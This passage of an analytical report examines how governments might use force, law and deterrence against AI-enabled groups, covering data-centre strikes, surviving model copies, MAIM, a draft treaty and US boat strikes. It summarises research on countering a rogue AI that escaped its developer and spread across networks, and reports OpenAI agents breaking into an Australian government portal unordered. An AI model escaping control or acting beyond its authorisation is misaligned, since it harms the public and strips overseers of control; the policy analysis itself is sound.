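In March 2026 a strike in Tehran hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's military and Revolutionary Guards. The Jerusalem Post reported that the bank would probably be unable to pay salaries for a time and would have to find another way. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before the strike. Hackers had also attacked the bank in June 2025 and claimed to have destroyed all its data, according to Middle East Forum's *Israel's Military Pressure Joined by Cyberattack on Iranian Regime Bank*. But the bank was reportedly processing military salaries when the 2026 strike hit, so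 either the hackers had exaggerated or the bank had recovered.

Financial pressure would be much less effective against a group that needs little money or uses stolen keys to get computing power, as some ARTEX users did.

### Copies of the model

A government can destroy most of a group's chips by finding most of its sites, but it can destroy the model only by finding every copy. Suppose each site has the same number of chips and one copy of the model's weights, and the government has an independent 90% chance of destroying each site. On average it will destroy 90% of the chips, however many sites there are. But its chance of destroying every copy is 90% with one site, 59% with five and 12% with twenty.

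The remaining tenth of the chips would at first run about a tenth as many copies of the model. A company that had relied on millions of AI workers would lose most of its power, while a gang that needed one good hacking agent might be barely affected. If the group kept up with the latest methods, it could then recover without buying anything. At the slower rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a tenth of the original chips could do the work of all of them after a little over two years, and at the faster rate after about seven months. Competitors would improve as well, so the group might regain its old abilities without regaining its lead.

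Surviving copies also weaken the case for preventive force. In the earlier two-period example, a state with a 0.8 chance of winning valued war now at 1.50 and waiting at 1.30. That calculation assumed that a victory in the first period would also settle the second. Suppose instead that the defeated group has a probability s of recovering by then. If it recovers, the state gets 0.3 in the second period instead of 1, a loss of 0.7. The value of war now is therefore:

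1.50 − (0.8 × 0.7 × s) = 1.50 − 0.56s

The state should wait if s is greater than about 0.36. In the earlier example of secret copies, the chance that at least one survived was 23% with five people and 64% with twenty. If one surviving copy were always enough for recovery, the state would attack the group of five and wait with the group of twenty. In practice a group also needs chips, so the chance of recovery is lower for a company that depends on a huge data centre than for a gang that can run its model on a few processors.

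Losing its files would do even less harm to a group using an open-weight model, because it could download the model again. Destroying its machines would delay it only until it found others. If the group rented the machines, a strike would also damage the property of a company, probably in a foreign country, that may have known nothing about the group. Asking the company to close the group's account could also cut off access to the machines within hours, though the group might soon open another account elsewhere.

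### Cyber operations and police takedowns

Police and intelligence agencies can attack a group's computers without bombing them, which may destroy useful records. They can copy those records before deleting them, and the copies may reveal members, victims and other servers.

The weakness of this approach is that criminals can return quickly. LockBit had a new site running within a week of the police takeover in February 2024. The FBI disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, but a partner of the gang attacked Change Healthcare two months later. Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software, stayed offline for about ten months after an international police operation in January 2021.

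An operation can succeed even if the group quickly returns. In May 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. Police had exposed the gang's partners and named its alleged leader, which made working with it riskier and damaged its reputation in a way that new servers could not repair.

The Bahrain data centres stayed offline far longer than LockBit did, but Amazon had to rebuild specialised facilities in a war zone, while LockBit needed only ordinary servers, which it could replace within days. The difference therefore doesn't show that bombing would have worked better against the gang. If police can seize a group's servers, bombing the servers instead would add little beyond the risk of casualties and retaliation. The case for strikes is stronger when a group owns scarce equipment, keeps it where no friendly police force can go, and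 is about to use it for something very harmful.

### AI spread across the world's networks

An AI system that had escaped its developer might run on so many computers that no government could strike them all. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme responses that the United States might be able to launch quickly and alone. It assumes the AI can survive without human help and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and the American government. It leaves out local power cuts and conventional strikes because they would be hard to extend across the world.

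One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks a global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. Nobody can be sure how much damage the pulses would do, since buildings shield the equipment inside them and large computing facilities may be especially well protected. The pulses could also wreck the power systems people would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

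Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But the network has many alternative routes, and organisations outside the United States control much of it. A capable AI might find ways round the shutdown, while hospitals, banks and emergency services lost their connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

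The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. Some programs might spread across networks and use up the computing power it needs, while others might find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work and less destructive than the other options, but they are still highly speculative. The programs that hunt for copies would have an advantage because a government could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But to win, they might need so much independence that they could escape human control themselves.

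Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, even if a government accepts enormous damage. He puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and agreeing on responses with other countries beforehand. His scenario is much worse than anything a criminal gang could cause today, so it is little evidence of whether a limited strike on such a gang would work. His conclusion still suggests that governments should not let a dangerous system spread, believing they could destroy it later.

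Advance agreements would also help against a group using rented machines. If host states and cloud companies had already agreed whom to call and what evidence they needed, they could shut down the machines in several countries on the same day, before the group had time to move.

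## How could the use of force escalate?

A government that attacks an AI-enabled group cannot control how others respond. The group, its host state or a rival power could then escalate the conflict by increasing its violence, scope or number of parties.

### The group hits back

Suppose a government bombs a group's data centre, but one member escapes with a copy of the model and rents a few processors. The group has lost most of its power, but he may still have access to networks it broke into months earlier, and using that access takes little computing. He shuts down a chain of hospitals. Under public pressure, the government widens its targets to include the rented machines, which belong to foreign companies, and anyone who might be a member. Each round of attacks harms more bystanders and removes more of the people who could have agreed to stop.

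Survivors won't always retaliate, because an attack could help the police trace them. A government can also reduce the danger beforehand by searching its networks for intruders and making sure hospitals can work offline.

A group that expects to lose its capability might also use it before any bombing starts. Suppose the group values keeping the capability at 1, losing it unused at 0, and using it immediately at 0.3 after accounting for punishment. It will attack early if it thinks its chance of losing the capability is above 70%. Officials could accidentally raise that estimate by moving troops, leaking a plan or setting a deadline the group can't meet. The group could also act without violence by publishing its model weights, which would permanently arm other people. It would give up little by doing this if it was about to lose the weights anyway.

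A believable offer reduces the group's incentive to attack early. If surrender would leave the group with something worth 0.4, surrendering is better for it than attacking early, no matter how certain it is that it would lose a fight.

### Other states join in

In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, India bombed what it said was a militant training camp near Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan treated this as an attack on itself. The next day it launched its own air strikes, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. It returned him two days later and the crisis eased, but two nuclear-armed states had exchanged air strikes over a militant group that was part of neither country's army.

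A strike on an AI-enabled group abroad could follow the same course. Even a host state that dislikes the group may feel it has to respond if foreign bombs kill its citizens. It could also retaliate quietly, by ending police cooperation or sheltering the survivors. The risk of escalation depends heavily on the method. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has considered how the United States might stop China from developing human-level AI first. He thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation and that bombing carries the most risk of escalation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The same is probably true of a host state, which can ignore a wiped server more easily than a bombed building. The safest course is to get the host state's consent, if it can keep the plan secret from the group.

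A rival power might step in even if the strike harms nobody on its territory. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of the AI company Google DeepMind as an extension of American state power. So if American troops raided an AI laboratory, Beijing might conclude that the American government was taking over the laboratory's AI. Beijing would be largely right if the troops seized the model instead of destroying it. China would then have its own reason to use preventive force, this time against a state. It might sabotage the laboratory, or offer the group refuge in exchange for the model's weights.

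Cyber operations could cause a different misunderstanding. A rival that found malicious software in its networks might not believe that the real target was a gang renting servers nearby. A warning through the planned US-China channel might help, but a rival with ties to the gang could pass the warning on.

### A company at war with its government

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) combines several of these routes in one story, which it presents as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

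In one scenario, robotics companies own fleets of robots by 2029 that mine, manufacture and build more robots. Legislatures can't agree on how to regulate them. Many employees come to trust their company's protection more than their country's, and those who disagree leave. Then spy drones from an authoritarian state approach one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in that state.

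The company's own government sends in the police. Fearing for their lives and freedom, the executives secretly launch a cyberattack on their government, partly to make the government more willing to fight the foreign state. The government traces the attack and uses military force, and companies in other countries rise against their own governments. One of these companies has secretly made a biological weapon and a vaccine. When a government attacks another company, the company with the weapon releases the pathogen and tries to trade the vaccine for its own safety. The bargaining fails and most people die.

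The starting point is the hardest part to believe, because AI companies are still far from self-sufficient. An unauthorised attack abroad is much easier to imagine, at least in cyberspace. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal without anyone ordering it, and the US government already plans to let vetted firms damage criminals' systems abroad.

A government would almost certainly try to control a company that had attacked another country, but it might not succeed quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator. If the firms involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup power also kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. A hostile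 company would presumably be harder to shut down than a cooperative one with a runaway system, and a slow shutdown would give frightened executives time to act.

The cyberattack on their own government is much less plausible. Executives who expect a fair trial have lawyers and a great deal to lose. Anthropic, for example, responded to the Pentagon by suing. An attack becomes more plausible if executives expect prison whatever they do, or if AI lets them act without staff who might refuse.

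The spread to other companies also looks doubtful. AI companies compete, and when the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, other suppliers stood to gain its work. For the conflict to spread, they would have to believe that they were next. Threatening to release the pathogen might have given the company some protection, but releasing it first gave up most of that leverage. Desperate people make such mistakes, but the scenario depends on one happening at exactly the wrong moment.

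This scenario has six steps: the attack abroad, the police action, the cyberattack, the military response, the wider revolt and the pathogen. If each had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six happening would be less than 2%. That figure is only an illustration, and it applies to one of many possible scenarios. The conflict could do terrible damage even if it stopped after three steps. The police action is probably the most useful place to interrupt it, because a guarantee of safe custody and a fair hearing would give the executives an alternative to fighting.

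### Deterrence through sabotage

States might try to prevent such crises by threatening one another's AI projects in advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state tried to dominate the others by building it, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state would expect this and so be deterred from trying.

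The sabotage could become more severe in steps. A state might begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the site only if these failed. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to one another beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general war. They also suggest building large data centres away from cities. They deny that they are advocating attacks.

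Critics doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while nobody has agreed what kind of AI project would justify an attack. States can't see much of each other's work, may not know who sabotaged them, and can't be sure they could hit back. The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that a rival's progress is hard to observe. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress, which would make the threat less believable.

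*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who hasn't heard of it. Deterrence would also probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would keep making dangerous projects easier. Rivals might also build AI that strongly favours its owner and polices everyone else, which could make the AI more likely to seek power for itself. But the paper accepts that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too.

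In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival, and that the right measures can make such threats less dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) partly addresses the problem of visibility by suggesting that states could improve their ability to watch and sabotage one another until deterrence was stable.

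The reply is persuasive about what frightened states would threaten, but it doesn't show that those threats would keep the peace. If states will make them anyway, unclear limits and poor visibility become more worrying. Improving visibility is also risky, because an agency that breaks into a laboratory to watch it looks much like one preparing to sabotage it.

### Deterring a group without a country

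MAIM assumes that the actors are rational states with a lot to lose. For terrorists and other rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose keeping dangerous AI and the chips to run it away from them, but that helps little once a group has both.

A private group has no population and may have no territory, so a government can't threaten it with the losses that deter a state. The government could destroy the group's machines, but a group with hidden copies of its AI may expect to survive that. The group's members still have lives, freedom, families and money. If the government knows who they are, threatening them individually may work where threatening the group doesn't. Company executives are the easiest to deter this way. Agents acting without orders may have nothing the government could threaten.

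The threat also has to leave the group an acceptable way to back down. This is harder than with a state, which remains a state after it halts a forbidden project. A group that gives up its AI may lose its influence, and its leaders may then face arrest.

Deterrence between states could still restrain private groups indirectly. If China threatened to sabotage any American project that came close to superintelligence, the American government would have a strong reason to control its own companies. But China might then hold the American government responsible for a company that the government could not control.

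### A treaty that permits strikes

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would set such limits openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than were used to train several existing models. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. These thresholds partly address the complaint that MAIM has no clear limits.

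Any member state could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that "a State or other actor" was building superintelligence, or was about to try. That wording covers companies and armed groups. The actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft tries to prevent misuse in several ways:

- Force is a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, states must first use measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
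- The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop, and must stop when the threat has gone.
- It may not use the action to take territory, change a regime or extract resources.
- An executive council, at first just the United States and China, reviews every action. If it finds an action unjustified, it can call for sanctions or make the attacker give up AI hardware.

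Other members promise not to treat an action that meets these conditions as aggression, and not to retaliate. The promise is meant to keep the host state from responding with force and rivals from misreading the action.

But the promise binds only members, and a state that shelters a forbidden project may well not have joined. The emergency exception is wide, because almost any fast-moving AI project could look urgent. A state needs nobody's approval before it strikes, and the two powers most able to strike are also the first reviewers, so either one would help judge its own case if it misused the exception.

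Scher and colleagues say they spell out the use of force because deterrence is central to the treaty and works better when everyone knows the rules. They cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The following year, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The strikes may not have caused that war, but they didn't settle the dispute.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign the treaty, and propose starting with smaller steps. They also answer the objection that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments, arguing that the present course could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. But the treaty would do little about a gang running a stolen model on a few processors, because the gang would be below both limits.

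### Showing restraint

A state that defeats an AI-enabled group may end up with the group's AI, and the state's rivals could then find it more alarming than they found the group. Hendrycks and Khoja say states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, but Patell and Guest think a state could earn some of that trust.

Invented numbers can illustrate models of this problem. Suppose each side would lose 20 points in a preventive war. Without a war, an aggressive state could later use its AI to dominate its rival, gaining 50 points while the rival loses 100. A restrained state would gain nothing from doing so. The rival attacks now if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20%, because its expected loss from waiting is then greater than its loss from war. If its estimate starts at 30%, reassurance only has to bring that below 20%, which is far easier than removing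 all doubt.

A state can't prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive state can match any payment a restrained one would make. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70 because it would also be buying the chance to dominate. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint works better. If the penalty is larger than 50, the value of that chance, even an aggressive state has no reason to break its word, and a state that keeps its word pays nothing.

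It is hard to find a penalty that a dominant state couldn't escape if it broke its promises. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promises, the host country could seize or destroy the chips, but it would have to act at once, before American forces took them back.

They also suggest more ordinary steps. The United States could appoint defence officials with a record of restraint, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, and give Congress more oversight of first strikes and covert action. None of these would be enough alone, and some could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might give the impression that such weapons were nearly ready.

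After raiding a laboratory, a government could reassure other states most clearly by destroying the model in front of foreign observers. It would lose a tool it might need for defence, and the observers still couldn't be sure that no copy remained. Sealing the model under joint control would preserve more of its value but leave other states more suspicious. Either step would be more credible if the government had announced it before the raid.

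### The dangers of doing nothing

Waiting to avoid these risks can also lead to escalation. If a group shuts down a port and the government doesn't respond, the group may conclude that the government is afraid of it. In fact, the government may not yet know who was responsible, or may be repairing its networks before acting. If the group then demands more, the government may end up fighting a stronger opponent over a larger demand.

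The government can correct that impression with a private message. It might say that it knows who the group is, name the act that would bring a military response, and explain what the group can still gain by settling. The government then has to be ready to carry out the threat, since failing to do so would make it look weaker than if it had sent no warning. It also has to avoid suggesting that it will attack whatever the group does, since that would encourage the group to use force early.

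Other groups will be watching too. Suppose there are 20 of them, and the first group's success raises each one's chance of trying something similar from 5% to 15%. The government should then expect two extra attacks, which it would overlook if it considered only the first group. Scher and colleagues worry similarly about states leaving the treaty they propose, and they note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

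Bombing the first group would not necessarily deter imitators. If the group survived, they would learn to store copies of their models in many places early and keep their members hidden. Imitators want whatever the first group got, so a government can discourage them by refusing the group's demands, undoing the damage quickly and arresting the people responsible, even if the arrests take months.

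## What does the law allow, and who takes the decision?

Whether a government may lawfully attack an AI-enabled group depends first on where the group is. If the group is abroad, the main obstacle is the host state's right not to be attacked. If it is inside the country, the government must follow its own criminal law and constitution, which usually put the police in charge.

### Force on another state's territory

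The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, which normally rules out a strike on a group inside another country. A government can lawfully strike if the host state consents or if the UN Security Council authorises force, though any of the Council's five permanent members can veto authorisation. Otherwise it has to rely on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

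Article 51 of the UN Charter does not specify who the attacker has to be. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. In 2005, in a case between Congo and Uganda, it declined to decide whether large attacks by irregular forces could also justify self-defence. Mexico has told the UN that the 2005 judgment prohibits force against non-state groups in another country, but the court did not go that far.

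The United States and several allies rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group may strike that group abroad without the host state's consent if the host will not or cannot stop it. The United States used this argument in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria.

Mexico convened an informal Security Council meeting on the question in February 2021. An essay in Just Security, a journal of law and national security, sorts the states that took a position:

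| Position in February 2021 | States |
|---|---|
| The host state must consent | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |
| Force may be lawful if the host has completely lost control of the territory | Austria |
| Self-defence covers attacks by non-state groups abroad | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Unclear | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St Vincent and the Grenadines |

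Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, an older count, found more support for the doctrine, with ten states explicitly endorsing it, including Russia, Germany and Israel, and six objecting. But they classified each state by the strongest support it had ever given, and some states used the argument themselves while criticising others for using it. Germany told its own parliament that Syria was "not able and/or unwilling" to stop the attacks, but in its letter to the UN it said only that Syria did not control the territory.

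Several legal scholars deny that the doctrine has become law. *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test* (Corten, 2016) argues that states as a whole did not accept it even over Syria. *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2017) finds that a few mainly Western states have not won the consistent, widespread support they would need to change the law. A government that strikes without the host state's consent can therefore expect some allies to defend it and many other states to call the strike illegal. China's position matters most because the country has many of the world's AI developers and would treat an unapproved strike on its territory as an attack on China.

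The doctrine also does not permit strikes in a country that is willing to help. If a gang rents servers in a country with working courts and police, the lawful first step is to ask that country to shut the servers down.

### What counts as an attack, and what may follow

Most states hold that only a serious use of force is an "armed attack". The Dutch government said in 2021 that the violence must reach a certain scale and amount to more than isolated incidents. The United States takes the unusual view that any illegal use of force is enough.

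The most common way to judge a cyber operation is to compare its results with those of a conventional attack. The *Tallinn Manual* takes this approach. It was written by a group of international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. A hacking campaign that killed hospital patients or wrecked a power station could qualify as an armed attack. Stealing data would not, so the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal fell far below the threshold. Whether purely economic damage can qualify is disputed, though France said in 2019 that it could if it was severe enough.

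Building or stealing a powerful model is not an armed attack either. Most of the states that accept self-defence against groups require an attack that is under way or imminent, so fear of what a group will do with the model is not enough for them. The classic test of imminence comes from an 1837 raid in which British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a ship private Americans were using to supply Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

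Some governments now use a looser test. In 2017 Britain's attorney general said that officials should also consider how likely and how large the attack would be, and whether they would get another chance to prevent it. That last factor could help a government that has found a group days before a planned attack and expects it to scatter, but not one whose only argument is that the group is getting stronger. Preventive force may make sense in bargaining theory and still have no legal basis in the Charter. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would create a legal basis, but only among states that joined.

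The United States again claims more freedom to use force than its allies do. It said in 2016 that once it has lawfully used force against a group, it does not have to show that another attack is imminent before each later strike, as long as hostilities have not ended.

Even against a real attack, force has to be necessary and proportionate. It is unnecessary if a cloud company can stop the attack in time by closing the group's account, and disproportionate if it goes well beyond what would stop the attack, for example by destroying every data centre in a region to disable one gang's servers. In an armed conflict, a government must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike. Such harm would be a serious problem in strikes on data centres that civilians also use, such as Amazon's in the Gulf.

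### Troops at home

A government needs no foreign consent to act on its own territory, but the people it acts against have a right to a trial. Under human rights law, officers may intentionally kill only as a last resort, to stop an imminent threat to life. The case for using soldiers begins when a group has enough weapons or armed robots to keep the police out.

In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The act does not cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command. Other laws let the military lend equipment and expertise to the police, so army engineers could advise the FBI on how to shut down a data centre but could not normally raid it themselves. Congress has also allowed military help in emergencies involving chemical, biological or nuclear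 weapons, which might include a pathogen designed with AI but would not include a hacking campaign.

The largest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, as California did during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. He can also send them without a request if rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law or deprives people of their constitutional rights. He must first order the people involved to disperse.

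A company whose robots blocked federal agents from entering its laboratory would fit this wording well, but one that refused an order and went to court, as Anthropic did, would not, because the courts would still be working. Much would depend on the president's judgement, which judges have traditionally been reluctant to question. Judges do sometimes intervene in domestic deployments. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused, in an interim ruling, to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois under a different law.

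Congress tried to limit longer military operations with the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The president must notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities". Unless Congress approves the operation, the president must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if they need the extra time to leave safely. The resolution does not define hostilities, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count, partly because American forces faced little risk.

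German law gives the government much less freedom to use force. The constitution lets soldiers fight insurgents at home only if the insurgents are organised and have military weapons, the police cannot cope, and the danger threatens the existence or the democratic order of the federation or a state. Either house of parliament can end the deployment. This rule would probably not let soldiers fight a group armed only with hacking software, however much damage it did. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because killing the passengers would violate their human dignity. The government also needs parliament's approval to send armed forces into combat abroad, although in an emergency it can ask afterwards. A German chancellor would therefore find it harder than an American president to begin a campaign of strikes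 quickly or to continue an unpopular one.

### How terrorist listing changes the choice

The US secretary of state can list a foreign organisation as terrorist if it engages in terrorism and threatens Americans or national security. American banks must then freeze its funds, and its foreign members cannot enter the country. Anyone who knowingly gives it "material support", which includes services and expert advice as well as money, can go to prison for up to 20 years. The law does not authorise military force.

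Listing can make talks harder to arrange. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human rights group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed movement on the list, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could prosecute such training. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. People may still speak independently in favour of a listed group, but they may not coordinate with the group to provide it with a service.

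A private mediator who coached an AI-enabled group on how to negotiate would run the same risk. So would a professional ransomware negotiator who arranged a payment to a listed gang, or a cloud company that knowingly kept the gang's account open. Cutting off the account is useful, but deterring the mediator may leave the government with no way to reach the group. The government can still talk to a listed group itself, as an American envoy did with Colombia's FARC guerrillas in 2015, and it can exempt some outsiders from prosecution. Officials who expect to need an intermediary should arrange the exemption before they announce the listing.

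This list covers only foreign organisations, so the secretary of state could not put an American AI company on it. A foreign hacking gang is a more likely candidate. Most definitions of terrorism require a political motive, so they have traditionally excluded criminals who want only money, but the Trump administration has moved away from that distinction.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the US military has been blowing up boats that it says carry drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. WOLA (2025), a human rights organisation that opposes the campaign and tracks official announcements, counts 249 people killed in 70 strikes by 30 November 2026. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* reports at least 246 deaths. The military has released videos but no evidence that the boats were carrying drugs.

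The campaign began with terrorist designations. The terrorist list included four groups in the Americas when Trump returned to office and now includes 24, according to *Killing Spree*, a WOLA report by Isacson and Walsh. In October 2025, according to Just Security's timeline, the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, told senators in a closed meeting that the designations gave his department unilateral authority to use force. That claim is hard to reconcile with the listing law, which deals with money, immigration and support for listed groups.

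The administration makes a fuller argument in a secret Justice Department memo, dated three days after the first strike and known to the public mainly through press reports. The memo reportedly argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with 24 groups on a separate, secret list. The groups are said to be fighting allied governments and using drug money to pay for it. On this argument, the cargo is a lawful target and the dead crew are either enemy casualties or collateral damage. The administration adds that it doesn't need Congress's approval because the strikes put no American forces in danger and so are not "hostilities".

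Critics reply that an armed conflict requires prolonged, intense fighting with an organised armed group, and that smugglers avoid fighting the United States because it would ruin their business. Without an armed conflict, the people on the boats are criminal suspects, and killing them without an imminent threat to life is murder. Isacson and Walsh also say the government contradicts itself by claiming to be at war when it justifies the killings but denying hostilities when Congress asks for a vote. American forces rescued three people from the boats they had hit and soon released them all without charge, which further weakens the government's case.

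The critics have the better argument, at least on the public record. Even if an armed conflict existed, the military would still have to distinguish fighters from civilians, and its intelligence may not be good enough to do that. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, the Coast Guard found no contraband on about one in five of the suspected drug boats it stopped, though nobody was killed as a result of those mistakes.

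Neither Congress nor the courts had stopped the U.S. strikes on alleged drug boats by the end of November 2026. The 60-day limit ran out in November 2025, and attempts to end the strikes failed in both houses. The families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 have sued for compensation under two federal laws, one on deaths at sea and the other on violations of international law (CBS News' *Families of 2 men killed in Caribbean boat strike sue U.S. government*). In November, Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first suit by survivors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026). Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, said in September that the attacks were unlawful and might amount to crimes against humanity, but he cannot order the United States to stop. The Pentagon's internal watchdog is reviewing how the military chose its targets, but not whether the strikes are legal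 (CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*).

A president could take the same steps against an AI-enabled group by listing it, declaring an armed conflict, and striking with drones or cyber weapons that put no Americans at risk. If the group had repeatedly attacked hospitals and power stations, he would have a stronger case than he has against the smugglers. But the boats were in international waters, while a group's servers are usually in another country, so a strike on them would also involve that country's rights.

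Doubts about whether an operation is legal can also make other governments less willing to share intelligence. Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands have taken steps to avoid sharing intelligence that could lead to a boat strike. A government searching for copies of a model across several countries would need other governments to share intelligence.

### Who advises and who decides

In the United States, the president decides whether to use force. The National Security Council brings together the vice-president and the heads of the main departments, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as advisers. The president's orders go through the defence secretary to the commander for the region. The chairman is the country's most senior officer but is not in that chain of command. The attorney general and the FBI would normally lead the response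 to a group inside the United States.

Departments tend to recommend what they know how to do, a pattern that the political scientist Graham Allison made famous in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose a gang abroad is shutting down American hospitals. The Justice Department wants the gang's servers intact so that it can charge the members. The Treasury proposes sanctions. The State Department wants to ask the host government for help and worries that a strike would end that government's cooperation. Intelligence agencies may prefer to leave the servers running and keep watching. The Pentagon can destroy the servers tonight and fears that the gang will have moved them by next week. Each department may be right about its own tools, but it has little reason to point out when another department's would work better.

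Legal advice is a weak check on force if the people who give it can lose their jobs for objecting. A White House can also turn to another department when one objects. According to press reports collected by Isacson and Walsh, Trump's adviser Stephen Miller first wanted the CIA to attack drug traffickers covertly. When the agency's lawyers resisted, he turned to the Pentagon, where Hegseth had already dismissed senior military lawyers, saying he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. The top lawyer at the regional command, Colonel Paul Meagher, objected to the boat strikes before they began, but more senior officials overruled him. The commander, Admiral Alvin Holsey, reportedly urged caution. He announced his early retirement weeks after the first attack.

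Once a campaign is under way, the decision can also move down the chain of command. Official announcements attributed the orders for 19 of the boat strikes to Trump and 14 to Hegseth. But according to WOLA's counts, all seven strikes between mid-July and the end of November 2026 came from the regional command. Delegating the decision saves time, but against an AI-enabled group it could leave a regional commander to judge how a rival power would interpret a strike.

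Officials may also ask AI systems how likely a strike is to succeed. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, accepts that such systems could process more information than people can and would not act out of anger or fear. But he warns that luck and morale are hard to measure, and that a precise percentage can lead officials to overlook the question of what success means. In his example, AI would surely have predicted NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011, which was never in doubt, but that forecast would have been little help in anticipating the country's later collapse. A further danger in a confrontation with an AI company is that the system advising the government might be running on that company's model.

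## How have states fared with armed and criminal groups in the past?

The best-known study of this question is RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), which traced 648 terrorist groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, with their members carrying on in other groups. The remaining 268 had ended, and most of their members had given up terrorism.

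Jones and Libicki identified the main reason for each of these 268 endings. They also looked separately at groups fighting an insurgency, meaning a conflict in which rebels try to overthrow a government or secede from it, with more than 1,000 deaths in total and more than 100 on each side. Their counts give these shares:

| Main reason the group ended | All 268 groups | 38 groups in insurgencies | 230 other groups |
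|---|---|---|---|
| It turned to non-violent politics | 43% | 47% | 42% |
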